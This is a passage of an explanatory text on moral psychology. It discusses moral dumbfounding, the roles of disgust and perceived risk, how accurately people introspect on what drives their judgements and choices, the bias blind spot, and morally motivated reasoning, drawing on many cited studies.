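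*Moral Dumbfounding*, the notes that accompany the lecture slides, also objects that Royzman and colleagues couldn't test the original prediction, which was that people would be dumbfounded more often by harmless taboos than by dilemmas like Heinz's. Their study didn't include a dilemma of that kind.

### Risk and disgust

A reader might accept that Julie and Mark came to no harm and still think they took a terrible risk. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, compare the siblings to a drunk driver who gets home safely. Nobody would excuse the driver because no harm was done. If participants in the original interviews were thinking about risk, the interviewer's standard reply didn't address their concern.

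Stanley and colleagues tested this online with the cannibalism story and a milder version of the incest story, in which Julie and Mark are first cousins. In one experiment, 205 people rated how likely the act was to have harmful consequences, how disgusted they felt, and how wrong the act was. People who thought harm was more likely tended to judge the act more wrong, with a correlation of 0.61 for the cousins story and 0.57 for the cannibalism story. Disgust was more strongly correlated with wrongness, at 0.80 and 0.71. People who thought harm was more likely also tended to be more disgusted.

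Because of this overlap, Stanley and colleagues suggest that earlier findings linking disgust to condemnation may have been due to perceived risk. Their own figures give that idea only limited support. Among people who saw the same amount of risk in the cousins' behaviour, disgust would still correlate with condemnation at about 0.67. Among people who were equally disgusted, risk would correlate with condemnation at only about 0.18. For the cannibal, the corresponding figures are 0.58 and 0.31.

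In the third study by Royzman and colleagues, by contrast, students who doubted that the siblings' relationship would survive were more likely to condemn them, and disgust made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for these doubts. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Royzman and colleagues were interested in physical disgust, whereas Stanley and colleagues simply asked people how disgusted they felt. Since people also report disgust at things like cheating, some of Stanley's participants may have been expressing their disapproval a second time. With only 53 students, Royzman and colleagues could also have missed a modest effect of disgust.

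Neither set of correlations shows what caused the judgements. Stanley and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, drawing people's attention to harms that could have happened but didn't. This made people's judgements harsher, so at least one reason affects what people think of supposedly harmless taboos. But this doesn't show that people who had no such prompt condemned the act because of the risk. They might have been disgusted first, and the thought of the risk could have given them another reason to condemn it.

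Uhlmann and Zhu suggest that condemnation may also come from judging the person more than the act. Someone who has sex with a dead chicken hasn't hurt anybody, but it is hard to imagine an innocent motive. People might therefore think the act less immoral than one that does harm, but a clearer sign of bad character. If the interviewer then asks what was wrong with the act, they may have little to say, because they object to the sort of person who would do it.

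### How often it happens

McHugh and colleagues have done most of the later work in defence of dumbfounding. They ran a new version of the interviews, then moved the task to a computer, and published the results in 2017. McHugh describes two indicators of dumbfounding from this work. People either admit they have no reason or offer something that doesn't amount to one, such as "it's just wrong" or "because it's incest".

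The results depend heavily on which indicator a researcher uses. Many people chose an unsupported declaration when the computer offered it as an answer, but fewer chose an admission of having no reason when the researchers offered that instead. Perhaps people dislike admitting that they have no reason, but a declaration may also mean something different. Royzman and colleagues found that people who wrote things like "Incest is fundamentally wrong" were more likely to think that breaking a moral rule is wrong even when nobody gets hurt, so "it's just wrong" could accurately describe what they believe. An admission is clearer evidence, although people who feel under pressure from an interviewer may make one too readily.

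In *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), McHugh and colleagues responded to the argument that participants had harm-based reasons all along. They set a higher standard than Royzman and colleagues by testing whether people could state such a reason, endorsed it when they saw it, and applied it consistently in other contexts. For instance, someone who condemns Julie and Mark for risking emotional harm should have some objection to other risks that consenting adults take for pleasure, such as boxing. Few people met all three conditions, and the researchers still found dumbfounding.

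This is good evidence that many people who agree with a reason on a list don't hold it as a general principle, but weaker evidence that the reason played no part in their judgement of Julie and Mark. People often apply their principles unevenly, and someone who overlooks the dangers of boxing might have thought hard about the dangers of incest.

Nearly all of this research used Western participants, but in 2023 McHugh and another group of colleagues reported results from India, China, and the Middle East and North Africa. According to the lecture notes, they found dumbfounding in every sample, but the story that produced the most dumbfounding varied. In Western samples, it tends to be the incest story. Among the Chinese participants it was the cannibalism story, and among those from India and from the Middle East and North Africa it was the footbridge dilemma.

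The footbridge result doesn't fit the usual accounts well. Pushing the man kills him, so participants can object to the harm without doubting the story. Yet after hearing that pushing him would save more lives, some admitted that they couldn't give a reason against pushing him. They may have had a reason that the interviewer's argument seemed to outweigh, which is different from having none. A researcher who studied only disgusting and supposedly harmless acts would have missed these people.

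Attempts to explain dumbfounding have had mixed success. Haidt and Björklund wrote in 2008 that giving people a distracting mental task during the interviews had made dumbfounding more common without changing their verdicts. One would expect this if finding reasons takes effort and making the original judgement doesn't. McHugh tested this explanation and one other in seven studies for his thesis, and found only weak evidence for either. In later published work, McHugh and colleagues made a stronger case that distraction interferes with people's reasoning in general, but the results for the incest story were inconclusive.

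### "It just feels wrong"

Suppose two people read about Julie and Mark, and both condemn the siblings because they are revolted. Anna says at once that incest destroys families. Ben says, "I can't explain it, it just feels wrong." Ben is right about what caused his judgement and Anna is confabulating, though most people would think that she understands her own judgement better. Anna has a better justification, because a risk to families is a reason against incest and Ben's revulsion may not be, but that doesn't mean she knows more about what caused her judgement.

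Remarks like Ben's seem to be fairly common. Stanley and colleagues note that many of the dumbfounded students in the original interviews eventually mentioned their own emotional reactions. In 2001, Haidt and Matthew Hersh found that people explaining why they condemned unusual sexual acts often mentioned their shock, disgust or discomfort. This counts against the idea that people are always unaware of emotion's influence or always hide it behind respectable reasons.

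It is less clear that these people were reporting a cause. "I feel that it's wrong" often just means "I think it's wrong". The answer that 15 of Royzman's students accepted mentioned both the lack of a strong reason and the feeling in the same sentence, so we can't tell which part they were agreeing with. And "it's disgusting" may be a justification, since some people think that an act's being repugnant counts against it.

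Even when Ben does mean that the feeling caused his judgement, he may have inferred this the way Haidt did. An interviewer has just rebutted every reason he could think of. He still thinks the siblings did wrong, and he knows that incest revolts people, so he concludes that revulsion caused his judgement. That is a sensible guess, but it rests on the same doubtful premises as Haidt's inference. If Ben's judgement came from a rule he learned as a child, or from a worry about families that the interviewer talked him out of mentioning, his explanation is wrong and Anna's may be right.

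To find out who is right, a researcher would have to keep the story the same, change how revolted people feel, and compare any changes in their verdicts with what they had said about their own judgements. The dumbfounding studies don't do this. They show that some people can't defend a judgement, but those people may know exactly where it came from or have no idea.

Once Ben had run out of reasons, he at least had a prompt to consider his feelings. Marta has no such prompt when she condemns Tom, because no interviewer could argue away what he did. Leftover anger might account for half of her harshness, but she would still always have a reason to give.

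### Reasons for anger and reasons for disgust

Marta's position may be typical of angry people. In 2011, the psychologists Pascale Sophie Russell and Roger Giner-Sorolla published experiments on how people justify anger and disgust. They first asked people to explain why they felt each emotion towards paedophiles. People were more likely to give substantive reasons for their anger, such as the harm to the child, and more likely to just repeat their negative evaluation when explaining their disgust, much as dumbfounded people say that incest is wrong because it's incest.

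In a second experiment, different people explained their anger or disgust towards seven groups that broke either sexual norms or other norms. They again gave fewer developed reasons for disgust than for anger, especially when the group broke a sexual norm. A further experiment suggested that reasons for disgust didn't readily come to mind, not that people were holding them back, because people were willing to use such reasons when the researchers supplied them.

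One likely explanation is that anger usually concerns something a person did. An angry person can point to the damage, who suffered it and whether it was deliberate, and these also serve as reasons for a moral judgement. Disgust can be a response to what something is like, which is hard to explain beyond saying that it's revolting. However, Russell and Giner-Sorolla asked people to explain an emotion rather than a moral judgement, and "because it's revolting" is a better answer to "Why are you disgusted?" than to "Why is it wrong?"

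If the difference carries over to moral judgements, people should recognise the influence of disgust more easily than that of anger. A disgusted person who runs out of reasons for her judgement has some cause to suspect that her feelings influenced it, but an angry person seldom runs out, and her reasons are often good. They would be just as good, and would come to mind almost as easily, if someone else had made her angry.

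## Measured accuracy of reports about one's own judgements

To find out whether an angry person knows what moved her, a researcher has to measure how much the anger influenced her judgement and compare that with how much she thinks it did. Asking for her reasons won't show this, because an angry person nearly always has a good reason to give.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs an estimate of how much something influenced an individual's judgements, her own report of that influence on the same scale, and a guess at the influence from an observer who has seen her answers.

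The estimate has to be about one person because averages can hide what happened to individuals. Suppose disgust makes half of a group one point harsher and the other half one point more lenient. The group's average stays the same, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that disgust had no effect, and would count everyone who reported an effect as mistaken. The effects Nisbett and Wilson calculated for the crisis-centre applicant were group averages.

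The observer is there because, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, accurate reports are evidence of introspection only if they are more accurate than an observer's guesses. Even if the observer did just as well, Marta might still have introspected, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways.

### An example with disgust

Suppose Marta reads 60 short stories and rates how wrong each act was, from 0 to 10. The researcher has written the stories so that the harm done and the agent's intention to do it also vary from 0 to 10. Marta rates how much each story disgusts her on the same scale. The researcher then uses regression, a procedure that finds the weights that best predict one set of numbers from others, and gets this equation:

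wrongness = 1 + (0.5 × harm) + (0.3 × intention) + (0.2 × disgust)

If two stories have the same harm and intention but one disgusts Marta five points more, she tends to rate that story one point more wrong. After rating the stories, she divides 100 points among harm, intention and disgust to show how much she thinks each influenced her.

| Factor | Estimated influence | Marta's report |
|---|---|---|
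| Harm | 50 | 60 |
| Intention | 30 | 40 |
| Disgust | 20 | 0 |

Marta has put the factors in the right order, and she scores very well on self-knowledge as measured by the correlation between the two columns, which is 0.93. This high correlation mostly reflects her knowledge that harm matters a lot to her. She says disgust had no influence at all, but it can change her verdict. For a story that scores 4 for harm, 6 for intention and 8 for disgust, the equation predicts a wrongness rating of 6.4, or 4.8 if she had felt no disgust. If Marta calls an act wrong when she rates it above 5, her verdict on this story depends on her disgust. To find out whether she knows about the disgust, the researcher has to look at the disgust row on its own.

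Marta's zero could still be right, because her disgust might result from her judgements or accompany another emotion that influences them. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, people judged 40 stories. The more disgusting stories seemed more immoral to them, but so did the more angering, saddening or frightening ones. An equation that leaves out anger may therefore count some of anger's influence as disgust's.

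Researchers can avoid part of this problem by varying the features of a story independently. *Deciphering moral intuition* did this with 786 people, changing whether the agent, the deed and the consequences were good or bad. In a low-stakes story, a good agent raised moral ratings by about 2 points compared with a bad one. In a high-stakes story about an airplane, the difference was less than half a point. So weights estimated from one kind of story may not hold for another. Feelings are also much harder to vary this way, because a writer can decide how much harm a story contains but not how much it will disgust Marta.

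### Choosing homes and films

The most thorough test of this kind is about everyday preferences. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 Americans. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or between two films. A table described each option by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, or plot and dialogue for films. The homes were hypothetical, but people who chose films had to watch the trailer for one they had picked.

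To estimate what influenced each person, the researchers first had to work out how she chose. She might weigh up all the features, giving each its own importance, and pick the home with the higher total. But people often take shortcuts, and the researchers allowed for three:

- choosing by a single feature, such as size
- treating every feature she considers as equally important
- noting only which option is better on each feature, not by how much

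Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which gives six possible methods, including full weighing. For each participant, the researchers calculated how well each method explained her 100 choices and which weights best fitted those choices. They also tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, and it identified the right shortcuts more than 80 per cent of the time.

Only 40 per cent of participants fully weighed up everything. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they may have marked some people wrong who accurately reported using a shortcut.

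After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature. They also read descriptions of the shortcuts and said how much they had used them. The researchers then compared these reports with their own estimates.

| | Homes (same choices for all) | Homes (different choices for each person) | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
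| The same, leaving out people who used one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Identified their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Random guessing would have identified the right method about 17 per cent of the time. People therefore knew a good deal about which features had mattered to them, but rather less about how they had combined those features.

In the other two studies, each observer watched all the choices one earlier participant had made and tried to work out that person's weights and method. The researchers paid observers more for better answers, an incentive the original participants didn't have. Even so, the observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. The gap was smaller for homes, perhaps because about half the participants chose homes by a single feature, and it is easy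 to spot someone who always takes the biggest home. Few people chose films by a single feature.

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. The scientists underestimated how well people know what matters to them. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and estimated weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them, and senior faculty had the lowest expectations, at 0.32. But the scientists were almost exactly right about how many people would identify their whole method.

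Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers found no reliable predictor of accuracy among reasoning ability, attention, experience with the kind of choice, and how introspective participants said they were in questionnaires. If that holds more widely, Marta's belief that she knows her own mind is weak evidence that she does.

### Whether this is introspection

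Morris and colleagues think participants' advantage over observers plausibly came from introspection, but say they haven't proved it. People could instead infer their weights from things they know about themselves that an observer doesn't, such as which homes they have chosen before, or that they can't stand living in a small one.

The researchers found two pieces of evidence against this explanation. Participants with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were watching. However, a woman's belief that she hates small homes may come from one miserable year in a studio flat, which another woman of the same age and race might not have had.

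Many participants may also have simply remembered a rule they had adopted. Someone who decides to choose the biggest home, and does so a hundred times, can easily report it. The researchers had also told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Remembering one's own rule is real self-knowledge, and an observer has to infer the rule from the choices, but it is different from noticing an influence one never decided on. Remembered rules can't fully explain the accuracy, because people who considered many features at once were also fairly accurate.

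Morris and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which researchers change how participants choose in a way they couldn't easily predict, such as with a subtle visual cue, and see whether the participants can report the change.

### A less favourable result

People did worse when Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, asked them about choosing schools. In the first study, 191 people made 14 choices, each between three hypothetical high schools that differed on seven features, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.52, and it ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across four studies. Parents had the same difficulty as everyone else. In roughly a sixth to a fifth of decisions, the stated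 weights predicted a different choice from the estimated weights.

Even perfectly accurate reports would not have produced a correlation of 1 on this test, because fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of someone's weights. Cash and Oppenheimer therefore simulated people who chose strictly according to the weights that participants had reported, which made those reports perfectly accurate. The simulated people's average correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.52 for the real participants. Even 0.79 may be too high a standard for real people, since the simulated people never had a lapse of attention or changed their minds halfway through.

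The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers calculated their correlations differently. For homes and films, they compared the features with one another for each person. Someone with typical preferences can do well on this measure just by knowing that most people care more about size than about traffic. For schools, they compared people with one another on each feature. Knowing that graduation rates matter to most parents doesn't help there, because the test is whether the parents who say they care most about graduation rates are the ones whose choices depend on them most. But the observers in the study of homes presumably knew what most people want in a home, and they were still less accurate than the people who had chosen.

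### Awareness of eleven biases

Disgust and leftover anger are more like biases than like the features of a home, since people don't usually set out to use them. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases. These included the anchoring effect, in which a number someone has just seen pulls her next estimate towards it. They also included the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects more specific judgements, as when students who watched the cold version of the teacher found his accent irritating. Participants did tasks designed to produce these biases, then reported whether and how each bias had influenced them. Across the tasks, the correlation between reported and actual influence was between 0.3 and 0.45.

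With correlations of this size, people's reports account for 9 to 20 per cent of the variation in how biased they were. Suppose we pick two people at random and guess that the one who reports more influence was influenced more. If both measures follow bell curves, we would be right about 60 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.3 and 65 per cent with 0.45, compared with 50 per cent if we tossed a coin.

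That shows people's reports were at least somewhat related to how biased they were. Morris and colleagues found that many participants were almost perfectly aware of their biases, so others must have been much less aware, rather than everyone being slightly aware. A short task gives only a rough measure of how biased a person is, and this noise lowers the correlation, so people may know more than these figures suggest.

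A correlation can also make people look more aware than they are. Suppose an anchor shifts three people's estimates by 10, 20 and 30 points, and they report shifts of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect, but each person has missed nine-tenths of the influence. Similarly, Marta might correctly believe that anger sways her more than it sways her colleagues, and still think it hardly affects her.

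The correlations also don't show how people knew what had influenced their judgements. Someone who sees the number 900 and then guesses 850 can suspect anchoring without having noticed it happen.

People can also be aware of an influence without resisting it. *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* describes an experiment in which people chose between colours after seeing which colour each source supported. Some sources were labelled as 50 per cent reliable, so their advice was worthless, but it still swayed people's choices. Participants correctly reported this influence, and reported more of it when more of the worthless sources agreed with them. They may not have tried hard to resist, since the bias didn't noticeably reduce their accuracy. But if the same is true of moral judgement, Marta could admit that the landlord is affecting her opinion of Tom and still be too hard on him.

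### How far this carries over to moral emotion

These studies count against the claim that people have no idea what influences them. They provide much less evidence about moral emotion, because the homes and films came with tables of features, and the questionnaire afterwards listed the same features. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences that aren't listed for them in this way. Marta's phone call would be such an influence, since it wouldn't be on any list of facts about Tom.

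The wording of the questions matters too. Participants rated how much they had "cared about" each feature when choosing. For the size of a home, caring about it and being influenced by it are nearly the same. But Marta doesn't care about her landlord when she judges Tom, so she could truthfully answer "not at all" even if her anger at the landlord had made her harsher. Few people also want to admit that they condemned a colleague because they were in a bad mood, while they have no reason to hide that they like big kitchens. Morris and colleagues note that people may be motivated not to know about biases in their social choices, or not to reveal what they know.

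The correlations were lower in the bias study, which is closer to Marta's case. That would make sense if people find it easier to report the reasons they chose to act on than influences they didn't choose, though the studies measured accuracy in different ways. Marta can probably say quite well which facts about Tom mattered most to her, but much less well how much the landlord affected her judgement.

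This guess would be hard to check with the kind of experiment that has tested disgust so far. On average, a bad smell has almost no effect on moral judgements, so a researcher would need many ratings from each person to detect any influence, let alone find out whether that person could report it. Feelings about the act itself may matter more, but they are harder to change in isolation.

### The waived library fine

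No published experiment seems to have compared people's reports of how a feeling affected their moral judgements with both the feeling's measured effect and observers' guesses about that effect. The closest is *Unawareness of Self-interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Behavior* (Bocian and Wojciszke, 2014), a small study that tested whether people could predict how a personal gain would affect a moral judgement.

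Students in Poland came to a library to pay a fine for overdue books. The librarian charged some of them, chosen at random, and broke the rules by letting the others off. A few minutes after they left, a woman working with the researchers asked them to fill in what looked like a marketing survey, which included questions about how honest, fair and proper the staff were. Other students read a detailed description of the same events, imagined that the events had happened to them, and filled in the survey as they thought they would have. The table shows the average moral ratings, out of 7.

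| | Librarian waived the fine | Librarian charged the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Students it happened to | 6.22 | 5.30 |
| Students who imagined it | 5.07 | 6.11 |

The students who imagined the scene expected to think better of a librarian who followed the rules, but those who actually saved money thought better of the one who broke them. The same researchers had found earlier that this kind of leniency came from liking the rule-breaker, and that it disappeared if people already disliked him. The researchers think the students who imagined the scene mispredicted their judgements because they didn't consider how they would feel.

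This doesn't show that people can't introspect on how a feeling influences their moral judgement. The researchers compared separate groups of about 20 people and didn't ask the students who had been let off whether that had affected their ratings. Some might have readily said that it had.

The study does bear on whether people can tell that a judgement depends on a feeling. To work that out, Marta has to imagine that the landlord had paid up and predict what she would then have thought of Tom. The students got a very similar task wrong, although they had to imagine having a feeling and she has to imagine not having one. If she leaves feelings out of her prediction, as they apparently did, she will conclude that she would have judged Tom the same way.

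### Training people to introspect

People might report on their own judgements more accurately with practice. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, compares introspection to an experiment in which people who were busy with another task failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, though they could see the gorilla easily once they paid attention to it. Morris suggests that people miss many of the processes behind their judgements because they aren't paying attention to them, in which case they could learn to notice them.

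Many forms of therapy and meditation take this for granted, and people who practise them often say that they have become more aware of their own minds. But Morris warns that "aggregated anecdotes do not sum to good evidence". He found only a few experiments with objective measures:

- When researchers told people to attend to their automatic likes and dislikes, they could accurately predict their scores on a test of these attitudes.
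- People who received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy became better at telling when they were right.
- People whom an interviewer had carefully guided through their experience of making a choice were less prone to choice blindness.

The result on choice blindness seems the most relevant to explaining one's own judgements. But going over a choice in detail should also help people remember what they chose, and that alone could help them notice a swap. Morris says that, in general, these experiments can't show whether people became more aware of a process or just better at inferring it.

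He also gives reasons why training would be difficult. The processes behind a judgement may take only tenths or hundredths of a second, and the person has to watch them while still thinking about whatever she is judging. She may not like what she finds, and people who try to describe their experience tend to slip into explaining and justifying. Marta would have to resist talking about what Tom did, which most people would expect her to mention first.

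To show that training improves introspection, Morris suggests teaching people something unrelated to the influence in question, such as meditation, and then testing whether they report that influence more accurately. Meditation is unlikely to teach anyone a theory about, say, why familiar pictures seem nicer. Researchers could also give observers the same training. If it helped people explain their own judgements more than it helped observers explain those judgements, the improvement would be less likely to come from better guesswork.

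Training may also change what people are trying to report, as it seemed to when Cameron and colleagues taught people to tell their emotions apart. If someone says after such training that disgust didn't affect her judgement, she might be right because it no longer does. Researchers would have to estimate its influence on her again before deciding whether her introspection had improved.

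## Seeing bias in oneself and in others

Training in introspection will appeal mainly to people who suspect that something is influencing them, and most people seem to think bias is a bigger problem for others. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross called this tendency the bias blind spot. Their participants accepted that people are prone to biases such as wishful thinking, but thought themselves less prone than others. Another team replicated the finding in 2021.

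Anyone who claims to be less biased than average could be right, but if everyone in a group claims to be less biased than the group's average, some of them must be wrong. In 2012 Richard West and colleagues found that people with a larger blind spot for a bias, such as anchoring, were generally no less prone to that bias. People in the study of eleven biases did have some idea of how biased they had been, but they were reporting on tasks they had just done, which is probably easier than comparing oneself with people in general.

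### Looking inward and finding nothing

The usual explanation of the blind spot is that people look inward for signs of their own bias but judge other people's bias by how those people behave.

Suppose Marta asks herself whether her landlord affected her opinion of Tom. She goes over her thoughts and finds the report, the analyst and Tom's name on the cover, but not the landlord, so she concludes that he had no effect. But she would find the same thoughts if she had mistaken her leftover anger for a reaction to Tom, so the landlord's absence from them isn't evidence either way.

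The co-worker who overheard the phone call can't search her thoughts, so he goes by her behaviour and concludes that she is taking it out on Tom, but he could be wrong too. People rate others as more biased than themselves. Psychologists have usually treated the ratings of others as accurate and the self-ratings as mistaken, but the gap doesn't show which rating is wrong.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested this explanation against two others. One was that people with a large blind spot really are less biased, though West's results make this doubtful. The other was that the effect comes partly from how people interpret the researchers' questions. For instance, participants who read a description of a well-known bias in a questionnaire can reasonably infer that other people have it, but they learn nothing about whether they have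 it themselves.

### Naive realism

A person who finds no sign of bias in herself tends to think she sees an issue as it is, without her own wishes or feelings getting in the way. Psychologists call this naive realism. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept that the blind spot may help people think well of themselves, but argue that this isn't its only cause.

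Naive realism affects how people explain disagreement. Marta believes she sees the matter as it is, so she expects anyone with the same information to agree with her. Suppose Priya, who plays football with Tom, thinks he was merely careless. Marta may first think that Priya hasn't heard the whole story, so she tells her about the analyst. Priya still isn't bothered. Marta can no longer explain the disagreement by ignorance, so she decides that Priya is biased.

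Research on naive realism has found that people see those who disagree with them as biased or uninformed. Neither has to involve emotion, but emotion is an easy explanation. Marta can see that Priya is fond of Tom, and everybody knows that people stick up for their friends. Priya, in turn, has noticed that Marta is in a rage. Each could be right about the other and still believe that her own view rests only on the facts. If Marta's feeling were one of Hume's calm passions, she would be even more confident that only Priya was being emotional.

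People can admit they were biased in the past and still think their current beliefs are unbiased. For example, Marta might agree that she was unfair to a colleague after a quarrel last year, but insist that she is now judging Tom only by what he did.

### Biased for moral reasons

People don't always think that their beliefs come from an impartial look at the evidence. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people say, "I believe this, but the evidence doesn't support it," about some beliefs that they think it is morally good to hold. Cusimano and Lombrozo studied beliefs about matters of fact, and counted a belief as biased if something unrelated to its accuracy, such as the good or harm of holding it, had affected it.

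In the first pair of studies, 347 Americans considered claims such as that God exists or that genetically modified food is safe. They rated how strongly their evidence supported each claim and whether believing it would, for example, make them a better friend or more helpful to society. One group imagined giving all their evidence to a perfectly objective listener and estimated what that listener would conclude.

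Evidence mattered most. People believed 90 per cent of the claims they thought their evidence favoured, and only 17 per cent of the rest. But among the top fifth of claims by moral value, they believed 43 per cent of those their evidence didn't favour. They also felt fairly justified, with an average rating of 4.92 out of 7. Thinking that a belief would make their lives easier or them more popular had no such clear effect.

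This admission is weaker than it sounds, because the claims that the evidence "didn't favour" included those for which people thought the evidence was evenly balanced. People may also come to think a belief is good for them because they already hold it. And the studies don't show that people had identified what influenced them, because the researchers didn't measure that influence separately.

In the second study, Cusimano and Lombrozo gave 1,070 people a description of one of two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants. The tipping studies had similar methods, but one found that ethnic minorities left smaller tips than white customers and the other found no difference. Some participants learned the results before judging the quality of the study, while others learned only its aim.

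People who learned that a study had found a racial difference in tipping rated its quality at 3.49 out of 7, compared with 3.84 among those who knew only its aims. For the study that found no difference, learning the results barely changed the rating. Prior beliefs are unlikely to explain the lower rating, because people in a pilot study had tended to guess that Black customers tipped less.

Participants then said how disrespectful it was to form beliefs about someone's tipping from their race, and how much this opinion had influenced their view of the study. Those who had read about the racial difference put the influence at 4.24 out of 7, compared with 3.59 among those who knew only the study's aims and 3.40 among those who had read that there was no difference. They reported no extra influence from a similar concern about judging people by their sex, which had no bearing on the results.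 Across all groups, 74 per cent thought their concern about race had influenced them by the right amount.

So people reported more influence when there was more of it, but they also reported a good deal when the researchers could detect none. The gap between 4.24 and 3.59 is evidence of some awareness, although people would apparently have reported most of the 4.24 anyway. The researchers also named the influence in their question, just as Nisbett and Wilson named the power saw to the students who then wrongly blamed it for their ratings.

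People may also have inferred the influence rather than noticed it, as with the flashed photographs. Someone who objects to judging people by race, and has just found fault with a study reporting a racial difference, can easily infer that the objection influenced their view of the study.

### When the blind spot disappeared

In their third study, Cusimano and Lombrozo asked 700 people whether they believed the results of one of the tipping studies. Seventy per cent accepted that there was no racial difference, while 53 per cent accepted that there was one. Participants then rated how much a concern about respect had affected them, and how much it had affected others in the experiment.

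On the whole, people showed the usual blind spot. Those who accepted the racial difference rated their own bias at 3.60 out of 7 and other people's at 4.70. But those who read about the difference and didn't accept it gave themselves and others almost the same rating, just over 4.5. These were the people most likely to have let a moral concern affect their belief. Most participants again said that this concern had affected them as much as it should. The overall gap between self and others was wider when the researchers asked about wishful thinking instead of respect.

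The fourth study used an issue on which people had opposite moral concerns. Eight hundred participants first rated how risky it would be to wrongly conclude that puberty-suppressing drugs help teenagers with gender dysphoria, and how risky it would be to wrongly conclude that they don't. They then read about Dutch research on teenagers with gender dysphoria who took the drugs for about two years. Half read that the teenagers' psychological functioning had improved, and half read that their gender dysphoria hadn't changed.

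These concerns predicted which findings people accepted, even after the researchers allowed for people's earlier guesses about the treatment. People who worried more about teenagers getting treatment and regretting it were less likely to believe that functioning had improved, and more likely to believe that dysphoria had not improved. People who worried more about teenagers missing out on treatment they needed showed the opposite pattern. Both sides tended to cite the concern that fitted their conclusion, and over three-quarters said they had given each concern the right weight.

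This helps explain why pointing out a bias may not end an argument. If Marta tells someone, "You only reject that study because you're worried about teenagers regretting treatment," he may answer, "Yes, and so should you." He might have a point, since it can be sensible to demand more evidence for a belief that would do more harm if false. Cusimano and Lombrozo take no position on whether such reasoning is bad.

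### A moral motive and an emotional cause

Admitting to a moral motive is different from detecting an emotional cause. The people who doubted the racial difference said they cared about respect. Cusimano and Lombrozo didn't measure whether the finding had also made them angry or uncomfortable, or whether that feeling contributed to their doubts. Someone could correctly report her concern for respect but miss the feeling, or she could cite that concern because it was a respectable explanation for a reaction she didn't understand.

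Marta might say, "I'm being hard on Tom because somebody has to stand up for junior staff." She may well care about junior staff, and that may partly explain her judgement. But the admission doesn't help her find out about the landlord. It could even make her less likely to look, because she has already been frank about one influence, an influence she is proud of.

The studies also concerned factual beliefs, for which moral concerns count as an outside influence, whereas moral concerns are supposed to influence a moral judgement. If Marta says that fairness affected her verdict on Tom, she is giving a reason for it rather than admitting a bias. Her belief that Tom left the analyst's name off deliberately is closer to the beliefs in the studies. She might admit that she assumes the worst because letting a cheat get away with it would be worse than wrongly suspecting him. If she assumes it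 because she is still angry about her deposit, she has no similar defence.

### Whether people are flattering themselves

People might deny a bias because they don't find it when they introspect, or because admitting it would make them look bad. To separate these explanations, Cruz and Mata (2025), in *Motivated bias blind spot*, described the same bias to some participants in terms of its good outcomes and to others in terms of its bad ones. Those who read about the good outcomes showed a smaller blind spot. In a second study, the more desirable someone thought a bias was, the smaller their blind spot for it.

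Self-flattery seems to be part of the explanation. If failed introspection were all of it, the tone of the description shouldn't have mattered, because people would find just as little by looking inward either way. The description also presumably didn't change how biased people were compared with others, so at least one group must have answered inaccurately. But a favourable description shrank the blind spot without eliminating it, and failed introspection may account for some of what was left.

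The first study is the stronger evidence, because people might call a bias desirable after recognising it in themselves. But even in that study, a smaller blind spot doesn't mean better self-knowledge, since people who read that a bias has advantages may admit to it more readily without having noticed anything new. This also complicates the result of Cusimano and Lombrozo's third study, because people who thought respect was a good reason to doubt a finding had little to lose by saying it had affected them.

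### Moral conviction and confidence

People may also be worse at checking their own judgements on the issues they care most about. In *Moral conviction interacts with metacognitive ability in modulating neural activity*, Cao, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied moral conviction, which is how far someone holds a view as a matter of right and wrong. People in Chicago rated their support for various political causes and how far each view reflected their core moral beliefs. At least a week later, in a brain scanner, they had four seconds to choose which of two groups of protesters they supported more.

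Participants chose faster when a cause involved stronger moral conviction. The effect was small, roughly 37 to 69 milliseconds for each point on a five-point scale, depending on which choices the researchers included. By comparison, participants took about a third of a second longer when the protesters opposed something than when they supported it. Strong conviction also went with more activity in brain areas involved in emotion and in pursuing goals. This fits the idea that conviction is partly emotional, but these areas do many things, so their activity isn't a direct measure of feeling.

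Before the scan, participants repeatedly judged which of two circles contained more dots and rated their confidence. The task measured metacognitive sensitivity, or how well a person's confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. Suppose two people each get 70 per cent of the answers right, but one is usually confident when she is right and doubtful when she is wrong, while the other is equally confident throughout. The first has higher metacognitive sensitivity. People with lower sensitivity showed stronger brain responses to moral conviction.

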